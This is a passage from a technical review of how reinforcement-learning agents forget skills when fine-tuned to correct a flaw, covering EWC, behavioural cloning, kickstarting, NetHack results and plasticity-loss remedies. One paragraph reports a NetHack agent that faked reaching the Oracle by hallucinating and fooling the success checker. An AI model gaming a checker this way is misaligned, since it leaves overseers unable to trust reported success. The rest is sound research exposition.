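where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The importance $F_i$ is the diagonal entry of a matrix known as the Fisher information. For a policy, a program calculates it by running the old network on old data and averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability of its actions. If changing a weight would hardly alter those probabilities, its $F_i$ is close to zero and training can move it freely.

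The weighting in EWC is important. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on several versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, an equal penalty on every weight reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the new versions properly. With EWC, the network learned the new versions and retained the old ones.

EWC needs the old weights and one importance value per weight. It uses old data only once, to calculate these values. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 images were enough for a reasonably stable estimate in image classification. EWC also adds less computation to each training step than the methods that replay old data.

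The penalty is only an approximation, however. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it by adding noise to the weights of an agent that played the Atari game Breakout. Noise confined to the weights rated as irrelevant should have had no effect, but it did as much harm as noise added to all the weights and scaled down in the important ones. They concluded that their method had underestimated the importance of some weights.

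On the robot arm, EWC did better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than the other two retention methods. It tended to fail in networks with two hidden layers, perhaps because its penalty left too few weights free to learn the new stages. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, EWC preserved the agent's success in Room 7. The agent learned faster than with ordinary fine-tuning, but its overall return levelled off at a lower value.

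#### Behavioural cloning on stored states

Behavioural cloning (BC) usually means training a policy to imitate recorded actions. As a retention method, it trains the fine-tuned policy to imitate the old one in a stored set of old states, $\mathcal{B}$. It adds the penalty

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big],$$

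where $\pi_*$ is the old policy and $\pi_\theta$ the current one. Suppose the old policy jumps with probability 0.95 in some state and otherwise walks. The penalty there is about 0.5 if the new policy jumps half the time, and about 2.65 if it jumps only 5% of the time.

This method needs old states and the old policy's action probabilities in them, but no rewards. It succeeds where ordinary fine-tuning fails because every update includes data from FAR, even when the agent cannot yet get there. The weights can change as much as necessary, as long as the behaviour in the stored states stays the same. EWC is closely related because, for small weight changes, its penalty approximates this KL divergence but ignores how pairs of weights interact. The approximation becomes less reliable as the weights move further from their old values.

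BC was the most effective method in both environments. On the robot arm, it worked well with every network size and any number of unfamiliar stages. The table shows the benefit of the earlier training on peg-unplug-side, measured as above.

| Unfamiliar stages before the familiar ones | Ordinary fine-tuning | EWC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
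| 4 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

The robot arm experiments used 10,000 stored samples by default. With only 100, the arm still performed well, although it lost more of its old skills early in fine-tuning. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, storing more samples always worked at least as well as storing fewer.

#### Episodic memory

Episodic memory keeps old experience in the store that SAC trains on. For the robot arm, Wołczyk and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of the old stages, including states, actions and rewards. They put these in a store of 100,000 steps and let new experience overwrite only the rest.

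The arm therefore kept learning from the old stages as if it were still visiting them. This method worked better than EWC but not as well as BC, possibly because it preserves the old actions only indirectly, through the rewards they earned. The researchers also note that episodic memory has seemed to work poorly with SAC in more typical experiments where an agent learns several tasks in succession. They could not simply add it to PPO in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because PPO is on-policy and can become unstable when it trains on old data.

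When using EWC and BC, the researchers protected only the actor and let the critic change freely. The agent needs the critic only during training, so forgetting in the critic does not directly affect how the agent acts. Letting the critic change would also be useful for a faulty CoinRun agent, because its critic has learned to value the end wall.

### What carries over to a correction

Wołczyk and colleagues measure success only on the new task, so forgetting matters to them only if it slows or limits progress there. The FAR states belong to that task, so the agent eventually returns to them. When the arm reaches the bolt again, or the player enters Room 7 again, the agent gets less reward until it relearns the missing skill. During a narrow correction, however, the agent may never return to the neglected states, no matter how long it trains.

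To see the difference, suppose the episode in the two-state example ends as soon as the agent reaches $s_1$, as a CoinRun episode ends when the agent takes the coin. The training score is the value of $s_0$, now $\theta/(0.1 + 0.9\theta)$, and it rises steadily with $\theta$. At $\theta = 0.5$, it has reached 91% of its maximum, but $f$ has fallen to zero, so the agent has completely lost the ability to stay in $s_1$. If training continues, $f$ rises again, but only because of the particular formula that links it to $\theta$. A real network would have no general reason to recover in this way.

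Correcting a CoinRun agent may still do less damage than fine-tuning did in the robot-arm experiment, because the agent keeps practising many of its old skills on the way to each coin. This resembles the experiment in which the familiar stages came first and the arm forgot nothing.

The amount of training also matters. Armstrong and colleagues trained their corrected agent for 100,000 steps, and the same number of steps was enough to reduce the robot arm's success on push-wall to zero. But step counts are a poor way to compare the two agents, because SAC reuses its stored experience and typically makes many more updates per step than PPO.

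The experiments also do not show how fine-tuning affects held-out levels. The rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* are always the same, and although the arm's starting and goal positions vary, the researchers did not set aside a separate set for testing. Starting the agent directly in Room 7 is still a useful technique to copy. If a tester saved states from the later parts of held-out CoinRun levels and started the agent there, an early death could no longer hide a loss of skill further on.

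Of the retention methods, BC seems best suited to correcting such an agent. The stored states could come from original levels that the agent completed. Running right and taking the coin at the end is correct in those levels, so imitating the old policy there should not conflict with the repair. Storing states from relocated-goal levels would be harmful, because the old policy runs past the coin in those levels. Kickstarting, a variant that applies the penalty in the states the agent currently visits, would have the same problem. It failed on both the robot arm and *Montezuma's Revenge* because it made the agent copy the old policy in CLOSE states, where that policy performed badly.

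EWC could make the repair harder. If the agent has to learn to see the coin, the penalty would resist changes to any image-processing weights that the agent also uses to recognise saws and enemies. This drawback might be acceptable if old data were unavailable during the correction, but a game that generates its levels from seeds can supply as much of it as an engineer wants.

The simplest option for such a game is still to include original levels in the correction, which PPO can train on without stored data. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* argues that a well-designed method can do without old data, but it concerns fine-tuning for a particular task, where the agent keeps practising what it has to do well. In a narrow correction that leaves out the original levels, the agent gets no practice on them.

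## NetHack: fine-tuning a nearly correct agent

Unlike the robot arm, which had never learned the first half of its task, an agent that needs correction can usually do most of its task already. Wołczyk and colleagues also studied an agent of this kind, a slightly flawed copy of a competent NetHack player. They trained it further to remove the flaws, but ordinary fine-tuning cut its score by almost 90%. Fine-tuning with kickstarting, a retention method, doubled the original score.

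In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels to find an amulet and carry it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon for every run, so an agent always plays on layouts it hasn't seen and can't score well by memorising routes. A test may still miss some of the agent's skills. If the agent never leaves the first level, for example, the test doesn't measure how well it plays deeper ones.

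### A copy that rarely leaves the first level

The competent player was AutoAscend, a hand-written program with rules based on human knowledge of the game. In 2023, other researchers trained a neural network with 33 million weights to imitate it, using 115 billion steps from its games. The network averaged 5,218 points as a human monk, the only character Wołczyk and colleagues used, and no neural network had scored higher at the time.

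The copy still missed some of AutoAscend's complex behaviour and long-term strategy. It rarely left the first level, whereas AutoAscend regularly went much deeper.

Wołczyk and colleagues call this an imperfect cloning gap. The agent plays reasonably well both near the start (CLOSE, here the first level) and further on (FAR, the later levels), but its small errors add up, so it seldom gets to FAR. Fine-tuning then works on the errors in CLOSE, and interference damages the agent's behaviour in FAR, where it gets almost no practice. The same gap can arise when the reward changes slightly between the original training and the fine-tuning, and some corrections work by making such a change.

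A variant of their two-state task shows how a small copying error can send fine-tuning in the wrong direction. The agent again moves from $s_0$ to $s_1$ with probability $\theta$ and earns 1, but staying in $s_0$ now earns 0.99. In $s_1$, it stays with probability $f$ and earns 1, or returns to $s_0$ and earns nothing. The value of $f$ is $2\theta - 1$ when $\theta$ is above 0.975, and approximately $1 - 0.051\,\theta$ below that.

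| $\theta$ | $f$ | Value of $s_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect agent) | 1 | 10 |
| 0.95 (flawed copy) | 0.951 | 9.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 9.79 |
| 0.08 | 0.996 | 9.93 |

The flawed copy leaves $s_1$ by mistake about 5% of the time and loses a full point each time. In $s_0$ it loses only 0.01 per step. Fine-tuning therefore lowers $\theta$ until it settles at 0.08, far from the perfect policy, whereas a copy that started above 0.975 would have improved to 1. The final loss in value is tiny, and the agent would stay in $s_1$ more reliably than before if placed there, but it has stopped going there on its own.

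### Scores after fine-tuning on the whole game

Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned the copy with a version of PPO, using the increase in game score as the reward. An agent trained by imitation has no critic, so they first trained one for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with three retention methods: kickstarting, behavioural cloning (BC) on stored states, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The table gives averages over 1,000 games with the final version of each agent.

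| Training | Score | Dungeon level | Turns survived | Exploration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 | 6,696 | 371 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 | 7,756 | 150 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 | 16,725 | 720 |
| Fine-tuning with BC | 7,610 | 1.70 | 22,895 | 959 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 | 24,436 | 1,551 |

Ordinary fine-tuning damaged the agent's performance, which never recovered. The final agent scored less than one trained from scratch. It survived longer but explored less than half as much, which resembles the two-state agent that ends up staying where it is.

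The EWC agent deteriorated after some training and finished 24% below its score before fine-tuning. It still scored higher than the agent given ordinary fine-tuning, so a reader who saw only that comparison could easily mistake the loss for a gain. Only BC and kickstarting improved the agent, by 46% and 103% respectively. Even the kickstarted agent was erratic, with some games reaching 50,000 points and many others ending at around 1,000.

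The researchers turned off PPO's bonus for varied actions whenever they used a retention method, which complicates the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning kept the bonus, some of its collapse may have come from the bonus pushing the agent towards random actions. The bonus cannot explain all of the losses, because the EWC agent trained without it and still got worse.

### Separate tests on level 4 and in Sokoban

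Wołczyk and colleagues also tested the agents directly on deeper levels, as they did with Room 7 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They let AutoAscend play until it first entered level 4, then saved the game. They made 200 such saves, and another 200 at the entrance to Sokoban, a side branch of the dungeon where the player solves puzzles by pushing boulders into pits. Every 25 million steps of fine-tuning, they had the current agent continue from each save.

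On level 4, the agents fine-tuned with BC and with kickstarting consistently did better than the one with ordinary fine-tuning. EWC helped only for a while. Agents lost their skill at Sokoban with ordinary fine-tuning and had trouble keeping it with kickstarting, but kept it with BC.

Solving Sokoban brings no immediate points, so training on the score does little to encourage an agent to continue. Abandoning the puzzle hurts the agent's later play, because completing it gives access to equipment important for the rest of the game. The test does not show whether the agents had forgotten how to push the boulders or had come to prefer other activities. A relearning test could help distinguish the two.

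In full games, however, only the kickstarted agent recorded any progress in Sokoban, averaging 0.04, compared with 0.00 for all the others. It had lost much of its skill at the puzzle but went deep enough to reach it occasionally. The BC agent had kept the skill but hardly ever reached the puzzle. A tester who looked only at full games would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which method preserved the skill.

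### The states that kickstarting protects

Kickstarting penalises the new policy $\pi_\theta$ for departing from the old policy $\pi_*$ in the states that the new policy visits:

$$L_{\text{KS}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The BC penalty has the same form but takes its states from a fixed store. In NetHack, that store came from about 8,000 AutoAscend games, so it included Sokoban states from the start.

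Kickstarting's penalty weights each state by how often the agent visits it. Suppose the agent spends one step in 10,000 in Sokoban and has almost entirely abandoned its old behaviour there, with a KL divergence of 2.65. Sokoban then adds only 0.000265 to the average penalty. A divergence of only 0.001 on the other steps would add nearly four times as much. Early in fine-tuning, the agent never reaches Sokoban, so its behaviour there has no direct effect on the penalty.

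On the first level, however, the copy already plays much like AutoAscend, so staying close to its old behaviour is mostly right. This keeps the agent good enough to go deeper, and the penalty begins to protect its behaviour on each new level as soon as the agent gets there. Kickstarting also covers situations the agent reaches through its own mistakes, including some that AutoAscend would never have got into. That could be why kickstarting beat BC overall, although the experiments do not isolate this cause.

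*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting in language models and robot policies also depended on the KL divergence between the new and old policies, measured on the new task. Kickstarting penalises something close to this divergence. But that may not be enough when the agent needs some skills only in places it doesn't visit during fine-tuning, as with Sokoban.

*Agentic-OPD* applies a similar idea to language-model agents that lose abilities during reinforcement learning, by training a model to match a teacher on data the model itself produces. To detect these losses, the researchers saved 100 versions of a model during one training run and identified the tasks that at least $k$ of the earlier versions had solved. Requiring several successes reduces the influence of luck. A tester could do the same with saved versions of a corrected game agent and a fixed set of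 held-out seeds, then look for levels that the latest version no longer completes.

### Keeping old behaviour and correcting it

Any penalty for changing the old behaviour also protects its faults. Consider a single state with a right and a wrong action. The old agent takes the right one with probability $q$, and it brings $\Delta$ more return than the wrong one. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best new probability $p$ for the right action satisfies

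$$p - q = \frac{\Delta}{\beta}\,p(1-p).$$

For an old agent that is right only 5% of the time, this gives:

| Gain from the right action divided by penalty weight ($\Delta/\beta$) | New probability of the right action |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 20 | 95% |

A strong penalty therefore blocks the correction almost completely when the gain is small. In NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues started the kickstarting weight at 0.5 and multiplied it by 0.99998 after every training step, so it falls to a tenth of its initial value after about 115,000 steps. If $\Delta$ is 1, that drop is enough to raise the probability of the right action from 55% to 95%. But the penalty weakens equally in states where the old behaviour was right, so a long correction eventually leaves that behaviour unprotected.

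Kickstarting worked in NetHack because the copy's old policy was a good guide on the levels it practised. It failed on the robot arm and in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the old policy was a bad guide to the opening stages. A faulty CoinRun agent on relocated-goal levels falls between these cases, because kickstarting would protect both its skill at jumping over saws and its habit of running past the coin.

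Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that retention can stop a flawed agent from improving, and that it may be hard to identify where the old behaviour is worth keeping. They leave this problem to future work, but an engineer who corrects an agent has to solve it in some form before training starts.

For a moved goal, the agent could train on original and relocated-goal levels together, with the kickstarting penalty only on the originals, where the old behaviour is correct. Adding BC on stored states from late in the original levels would cover places that the agent temporarily stops reaching. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest combining the strengths of the two methods but did not test a combination.

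Choosing which behaviour to protect by its outcome is less reliable. The drone repairs in *AeroRSI* protected the policy's actions only in successful flights, which made sense because crashes were the problem. But in CoinRun, the standard agent often takes a relocated coin by accident, so protecting everything it did in those episodes would mostly protect running right, the habit the correction is supposed to change. Selecting by score would also have excluded Sokoban in NetHack, since the puzzle earns no points at first.

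### The NetHack record since 2024

The kickstarted agent's score of 10,588 points still appears to be the best published NetHack result for a pre-trained agent fine-tuned with a retention method. Earlier fine-tuning brought smaller gains. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) reports that reinforcement learning somewhat improved agents trained by imitation, but all of them remained well below AutoAscend. *BALROG* (late 2024), a benchmark of language models on games, still listed a hand-coded program as the best NetHack player.

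The newer claims to the record come from agents trained from scratch, which have no earlier skills to lose. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained agents for 30 billion steps. Each agent has a controller that switches between policies with different rewards, such as points and health. With an extra reward derived from a language model's preferences, the method achieved what they describe as a new state of the art for the game's score. They compared it with other agents that had not started from a copy of AutoAscend, so the results do not show directly whether this much training from scratch beats fine-tuning with retention.

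Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, rewarded agents for revealing new parts of the map instead of for their score, because an agent can keep collecting points by killing weak monsters on the first level. After 40 billion steps, their agent regularly visited two branches of the dungeon and found the entrance to Sokoban about twice as often as the next best agent. They too claim the state of the art in NetHack, but they used a different reward and a larger set of actions, so their results cannot be ranked against the 10,588 points. To their knowledge, only humans have completed the game.

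The earlier comparison of retention methods still holds despite the weakness of the score, because the kickstarted agent also went deepest and explored most. More specific measures can be misleading too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that appeared to reach a character called the Oracle in 40% of games, an unprecedented rate. The agent had learned to eat a mould that causes hallucinations, which made a nearby monster look like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as reaching her.

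Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, used PPO to train two language models to play NetHack, giving them either the game's basic commands or ready-made skills such as exploring and fighting. The average gain in dungeon depth was 7.2 times as large with skills as with basic commands. They compared sets of actions, not retention methods. Even GPT-5, the strongest model they tested without further training, remained far from completing the game.

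Another option is to leave a model's weights unchanged and let it revise its own notes and tools between games. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent Plasticity* over 40 rounds of revision, with ten new NetHack games for each version. Claude Opus 5.5 improved from about 2,000 points to about 6,000. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420, and GPT-5.6 Luna from about 210 to 120, although small differences are hard to interpret because NetHack scores vary so much.

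An agent with frozen weights can't forget through interference, but a bad revision can still lower its performance. In the board game Go, Claude Opus 5 improved substantially until the last round, when it made an error in one of its tools and its performance dropped sharply. A developer can undo that kind of damage by restoring the previous version of the file.

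## Training the same agent on successive sets of new levels

A correction moves the goal and continues the agent's training on a small set of levels it has never played. The second change may do harm by itself. In CoinRun, agents trained on successive sets of ordinary levels ended up performing worse than networks that started each set with fresh random weights. Experiments on images and on other Procgen games suggest that a network's early training can weaken its performance on unseen cases while its training score stays high. Most of this research measures how well a network learns something new, not whether it has kept its old skills.

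### Ten rounds of CoinRun

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents in ten rounds, starting with 100 levels. Each round consisted of 5,000 iterations of playing and updating, which they judged long enough for learning to level off within the first round. If each iteration fills the buffer of 1,024 steps once, a round lasts about 5 million steps. They ran every experiment with five random seeds and changed the training data between rounds in one of three ways:

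- Shuffled images: the program cuts each image into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and rearranges them, with a new arrangement for every round.
- Replaced set: 100 new levels take the place of the old ones.
- Growing set: 100 new levels join the old ones, so the last round has 1,000.

One agent kept its weights from round to round. A comparison network was reset to random weights at the start of each round, then trained on the same levels for just as long. If the continued agent does worse than the reset network on the levels both are training on, Juliani and Ash attribute the shortfall to plasticity loss. They treat a shortfall on unseen data as a related difficulty, the warm-start problem, in which networks that start from earlier weights learn new data faster than fresh ones but generalise worse. Ash and Adams described this problem for supervised learning in 2020.

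Juliani and Ash report significant plasticity loss in CoinRun in all three conditions, judging by the gap between the continued agent and the reset network. They also ran tests on two other Procgen games, Jumper and Fruitbot, and found that the remedies described below ranked consistently across games.

The result is most surprising when each round replaces the previous set of levels. The game stays the same between rounds, and by the tenth round the continued agent has trained on 1,000 levels, compared with 100 for the reset network. Procgen agents usually generalise better when they train on more levels, so the continued agent should have had an advantage.

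Juliani and Ash present the CoinRun scores as graphs. They give significance tests only for a simpler game, in which the agent has 100 steps to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in a small maze. The table compares the continued agent with the reset network in that game. The $p$-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

| Change between rounds | Continued agent on training levels | Continued agent on unseen levels |
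|---|---|---|
| Shuffled images | Worse ($p = 0.04$) | Worse ($p = 0.02$) |
| Replaced set | Worse ($p = 0.47$) | Worse ($p = 0.40$) |
| Growing set | Better ($p = 0.38$) | Worse ($p = 0.26$) |

Only the gaps for shuffled images are statistically significant. These tests don't support Juliani and Ash's description of the decline with replaced levels as clear, although a moderate gap could easily go undetected with five runs per method. A correction with relocated goals leaves the images intact, so it is more like the replaced or growing set than the shuffled images.

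### Worse than a fresh network, or worse than before

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of unseen levels before extra training and 84% afterwards, while a fresh network trained on the same new levels reaches 88%. The agent has learned less well than the fresh network, but the extra training has not damaged it. If the agent had fallen to 74% while the fresh network reached only 62%, the training would have damaged it, but starting again would have been worse. An engineer who corrects an agent mainly needs to compare its new score with its earlier one.

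Loss of plasticity is easy to confuse with forgetting because "plasticity" has more than one meaning. *AltNet* (2025) points out that researchers use the word both for how well a network generalises to unseen data and for whether it can keep improving on its training objective. Neither meaning covers how much a network retains from earlier training.

In the replaced-set condition, comparing the continued agent with a reset network should give roughly the same result as comparing it with its own first-round score. Each round is as hard as the last on average, so a reset network should score about the same in round ten as in round one, when it and the continued agent train identically. If the continued agent has dropped below the reset network by round ten, it has therefore probably dropped below its own first-round score too. With a growing set, the reset network should improve on unseen levels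 as training levels are added, so the continued agent can beat its earlier score and still score below the reset network.

The replaced-set condition is the closest CoinRun experiment to the missing measurement on held-out original levels. Its unseen levels are ordinary ones, and Juliani and Ash plot the change in score since the end of the first round. A lasting fall in score on the unseen levels would show that further training on small sets can reduce general skill even when the goal stays where it was. But their written conclusion for CoinRun is based on the gap with the reset network and doesn't separate unseen levels from training levels.

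They do not describe retesting the levels from earlier rounds. With a growing set, the old levels stay in training, but the reported score averages them with the new ones. With a replaced set, the agent might have entirely forgotten the layouts from round one without this affecting the training scores. A retest would only require running the final agent on the first 100 seeds.

The experiment also suggests a second control, in addition to the first section's copy of the agent that trains for equally long on its original levels. If the correction uses 100 levels with the goal moved, another copy could train on 100 new levels with the goal in its usual place. A performance loss in both this copy and the corrected agent would come from training on the small new set, while a loss in only the corrected agent would come from moving the goal.

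### Good training scores with weaker features

Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) asked in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* whether changes in the early training data have lasting effects. An agent's data always change early in training because its improving policy reaches new states. To study these effects in a more controlled setting, they trained networks to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

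During the first 1,000 passes through the data, the researchers altered the training images or their labels and gradually removed the alteration. All the networks then trained on the full, correct data for another 1,500 passes. The table gives their errors at the end of training.

| Alteration during the first 1,000 passes | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Some labels drawn at random again on every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
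| Some labels consistently wrong | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Only part of the images available | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The training errors were almost the same, but starting with only part of the images raised the test error by more than half. The standard deviations of the test errors are all below 1 percentage point. These figures compare different networks at the end of training, so they do not show that any network became worse during training.

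#### Legacy features

Igl and colleagues explain the result with what they call the legacy feature hypothesis. A feature is an aspect of the input that a network has learned to respond to. When the data change, the network tends to reuse features it already has. If an old feature works well enough on the new training data, training does little to replace it, even if a new one would generalise better.

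If the hypothesis is right, mediocre features should do more harm than useless ones, because the network will not reuse a useless feature. To test this, the researchers first trained networks for 700 passes on data altered to a fixed degree. They then measured how useful the networks' features were by freezing them and training only a new final layer on the full, correct data. Finally, they trained all layers of the original networks on the correct data for another 800 passes.

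Features that gave a test accuracy of only about 30% after the first phase hardly affected the final result, while features that gave about 60% lowered it markedly. Networks that had started on almost useless data recovered well, which is also evidence against a general loss of flexibility as the main cause.

The researchers also predicted that a network relying on mediocre features would need more of them to tell the images apart. They put the networks' internal responses to 10,000 test images into a matrix and calculated its singular values, which measure how strongly the responses vary in each independent direction. As predicted, the responses varied noticeably in more directions in the networks with mediocre early features.

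A faulty CoinRun agent may start its correction with this kind of feature. It handles hazards well, but the network patterns that jbkjr and Langosco found on moved-coin levels responded to a mixture of coins, buzzsaws and coloured ground. During a correction, the agent might rely on these patterns instead of learning to recognise the coin alone. It would then take the coin on most of the correction levels but miss it in unfamiliar surroundings, and a tester would see a gap between the two lower cells of the two-by-two table. Nobody has tested this, and the evidence for the hypothesis comes from image classification.

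### Copying an agent into a fresh network

If the problem lies in a network's features and not in its predictions on the training data, a new network could learn from those predictions. Igl and colleagues tested this by training new networks on the training images, using the impaired networks' predictions as labels in place of the true ones. The new networks matched the test accuracy of networks trained on unaltered data throughout.

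Their reinforcement-learning method, Iterated Relearning (ITER), applies the same idea repeatedly. A teacher agent trains with PPO for a while. The program then creates a student with the same architecture and fresh random weights, and trains it to match the teacher's outputs, a process called distillation. The program then discards the teacher, and the student becomes the next teacher.

With $\pi$ and $V$ for the teacher's policy and value function, and $\pi'$ and $V'$ for the student's, the student minimises

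$$\alpha_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi')\big] + \alpha_V\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V - V')^2\big] + L_{\text{PG}} + \lambda L_{\text{TD}}.$$

The first two terms make the student copy the teacher in the states the teacher visits. Their weights shrink to zero during the distillation phase. The last two terms train the student's policy and critic on the game's reward, so that it doesn't perform worse than the teacher when it takes over. In the main experiments, teacher and student learned from the same batches of play, so the student needed no extra games.

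The researchers tested ITER on six Procgen games (StarPilot, Dodgeball, Climber, Ninja, Fruitbot and BigFish), using 500 levels of each for training and unseen levels for testing. Adding ITER to PPO raised the average test return across the six games. ITER also improved a second method designed to help agents generalise. All the agents already used weight decay, a common precaution that keeps weights small, but it had not removed the problem.

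In BigFish, ITER improved the return on both training and unseen levels, so better learning in general could explain the gain. In Climber, only the return on unseen levels improved, so a developer who looked only at training scores would have seen no reason to prefer the ITER agent.

The cause of the improvement is less certain. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that distilling a network into an identical one can raise test accuracy even when the training data never change, and their Procgen experiments do not separate this effect from that of removing legacy features. The team left out CoinRun and Maze, the two games most relevant to goal misgeneralization, because test scores there had stopped improving after a very short initial jump.

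The ITER experiments also used the same 500 levels throughout, so there were no earlier levels to retest. They compared agents trained with and without ITER, rather than one agent's scores before and after a correction.

#### What the fresh network would miss

Using ITER during a narrow correction could destroy skills the engineer wants to keep. The student learns only from the states the teacher currently visits. If every coin is in the first fifth of the level, the teacher soon stops going further, and the student gets no examples of how to play the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning at least starts from weights that contain those skills.

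Adding original levels to the distillation data would avoid this. The student would then learn the old behaviour on those levels and the corrected behaviour on levels with a moved coin. The choice of data would matter more than in ordinary fine-tuning, because a fresh student learns only from the distillation and its later training.

### Remedies that pull the weights back

Copying the whole agent can restore a network's ability to learn, as can methods that act on the weights or on the signals between layers. Across 27 combinations of method and condition in the jewel game, Juliani and Ash found that networks with larger weights had lost more of their performance on training levels ($p = 0.004$). They also linked poor generalisation to dead units, parts of the network that output zero for every input and so receive no signal to change. These are correlations, and Juliani and Ash do not claim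 to have established a cause.

*Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 13 remedies in one software package and includes a Procgen test in which a PPO agent trains on ten successive sets of levels for 2 million steps each. Two of the most effective remedies in Juliani and Ash's experiments change the weights directly, and a third changes how signals pass through the network.

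Shrink and perturb replaces the current weights $\theta$ with

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,\theta + \beta\,\theta_{\text{fresh}},$$

where $\theta_{\text{fresh}}$ is a new random draw of the kind that normally initialises the network. Juliani and Ash tried this once per round with $\beta = 0.5$, which makes the new weights half old and half random. They also tried a soft version with $\beta = 10^{-6}$ after every update. According to their settings, each iteration includes 48 updates if it uses one buffer, so a CoinRun round has 240,000. With no other training, the old weights would shrink to $(1-10^{-6})^{240{,}000} \approx 79\%$ of their size in one round.

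Regenerative regularization adds a penalty for moving away from the network's first random weights, $\theta_0$:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2.$$

Layer normalization rescales the signals arriving at a layer's units without constraining the weights. For each input, it changes each signal $h_i$ to $(h_i - m)/s$, where $m$ is the average of the signals and $s$ is their standard deviation. At least one rescaled signal is then positive for every input, so the layer's units can never all be inactive at once.

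In CoinRun, soft shrink and perturb, regenerative regularization and layer normalization were all effective. Resetting only the final layer, adding a fresh final layer beside a frozen old one, and using a different activation function did not fully resolve the problem. The researchers had chosen the strength of each remedy using the shuffled images, so other settings might have worked better for new levels.

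A remedy can also improve the training score without helping on unseen levels. In the jewel game with shuffled images, layer normalization let the continued agent match the reset network on training levels. But on unseen levels, the agent with layer normalization did significantly worse than the continued agent with no remedy. Adding soft shrink and perturb or regenerative regularization removed this weakness.

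*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle et al., 2024) likewise found that no single remedy was enough in all cases, because several independent mechanisms cause plasticity loss. Combining layer normalization with weight decay was highly effective, including in Atari games.

#### The conflict with retention methods

Shrink and perturb and regenerative regularization pull the network back towards its untrained state. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the retention method that penalises changes to important weights, holds it near its trained state. For a single weight with initial value $\theta_0$ and trained value $\theta^*$, the two penalties together are smallest at

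$$\theta = \frac{a\,\theta_0 + b\,\theta^*}{a + b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are their strengths. If the weight began at 0.1, ended training at 0.9 and both penalties are equally strong, they pull it to 0.5. That value may support neither the old skill nor fast learning.

EWC's importance values could reduce the conflict. If $b$ were large for the weights that matter and small for the others, the weights that matter would stay near their trained values and the others would move back towards their starting points. This depends on accurate importance values, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that theirs underestimated some weights. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) likewise notes that an agent must update to succeed in a changed environment, but that it is unclear which old weights or data to preserve.

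A strong shrink and perturb step just before a correction would be especially risky. In a network with six layers, ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input) and no constant terms, halving every weight divides the outputs by $2^6 = 64$. Action probabilities of 99% and 1% would become about 52% and 48%, even before the random perturbation. The agent would still slightly prefer the right action but would play almost at random.

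It would then die at early hazards and seldom reach the later ones, much like the robot arm that could not get past its first stage. As it improved again, it would practice only on the correction levels. Juliani and Ash measured performance at the end of each round, after the agent had time to recover on that round's levels. Their results do not show what such a step does to skills that the new levels leave out.

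Behavioural cloning creates less of a conflict, because it constrains the agent's behaviour in stored states rather than its weights. An engineer could therefore combine it with regenerative regularization, or distil the agent into a fresh network using data that includes original levels. Juliani and Ash did not test retention methods, and the studies of forgetting described earlier did not test these remedies.

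### Whether one correction is long enough

Most demonstrations of plasticity loss involve many changes, whereas a correction involves only one. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) used Slippery Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks on ground whose friction changes every 2 million steps. Over 100 million steps, or about 50 changes, PPO did substantially worse than versions with shrink and perturb or a penalty on large weights. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) changed the game and scrambled the input channels every 15 million steps, and PPO gradually lost its ability to learn. That experiment ran for 1.2 billion steps, or 80 stages.

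In one of the shorter tests, *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) trained a single PPO agent on four simulated bodies in turn, for 1 million steps each, and completed the cycle three times. The agent still had to adapt to a change of body 11 times.

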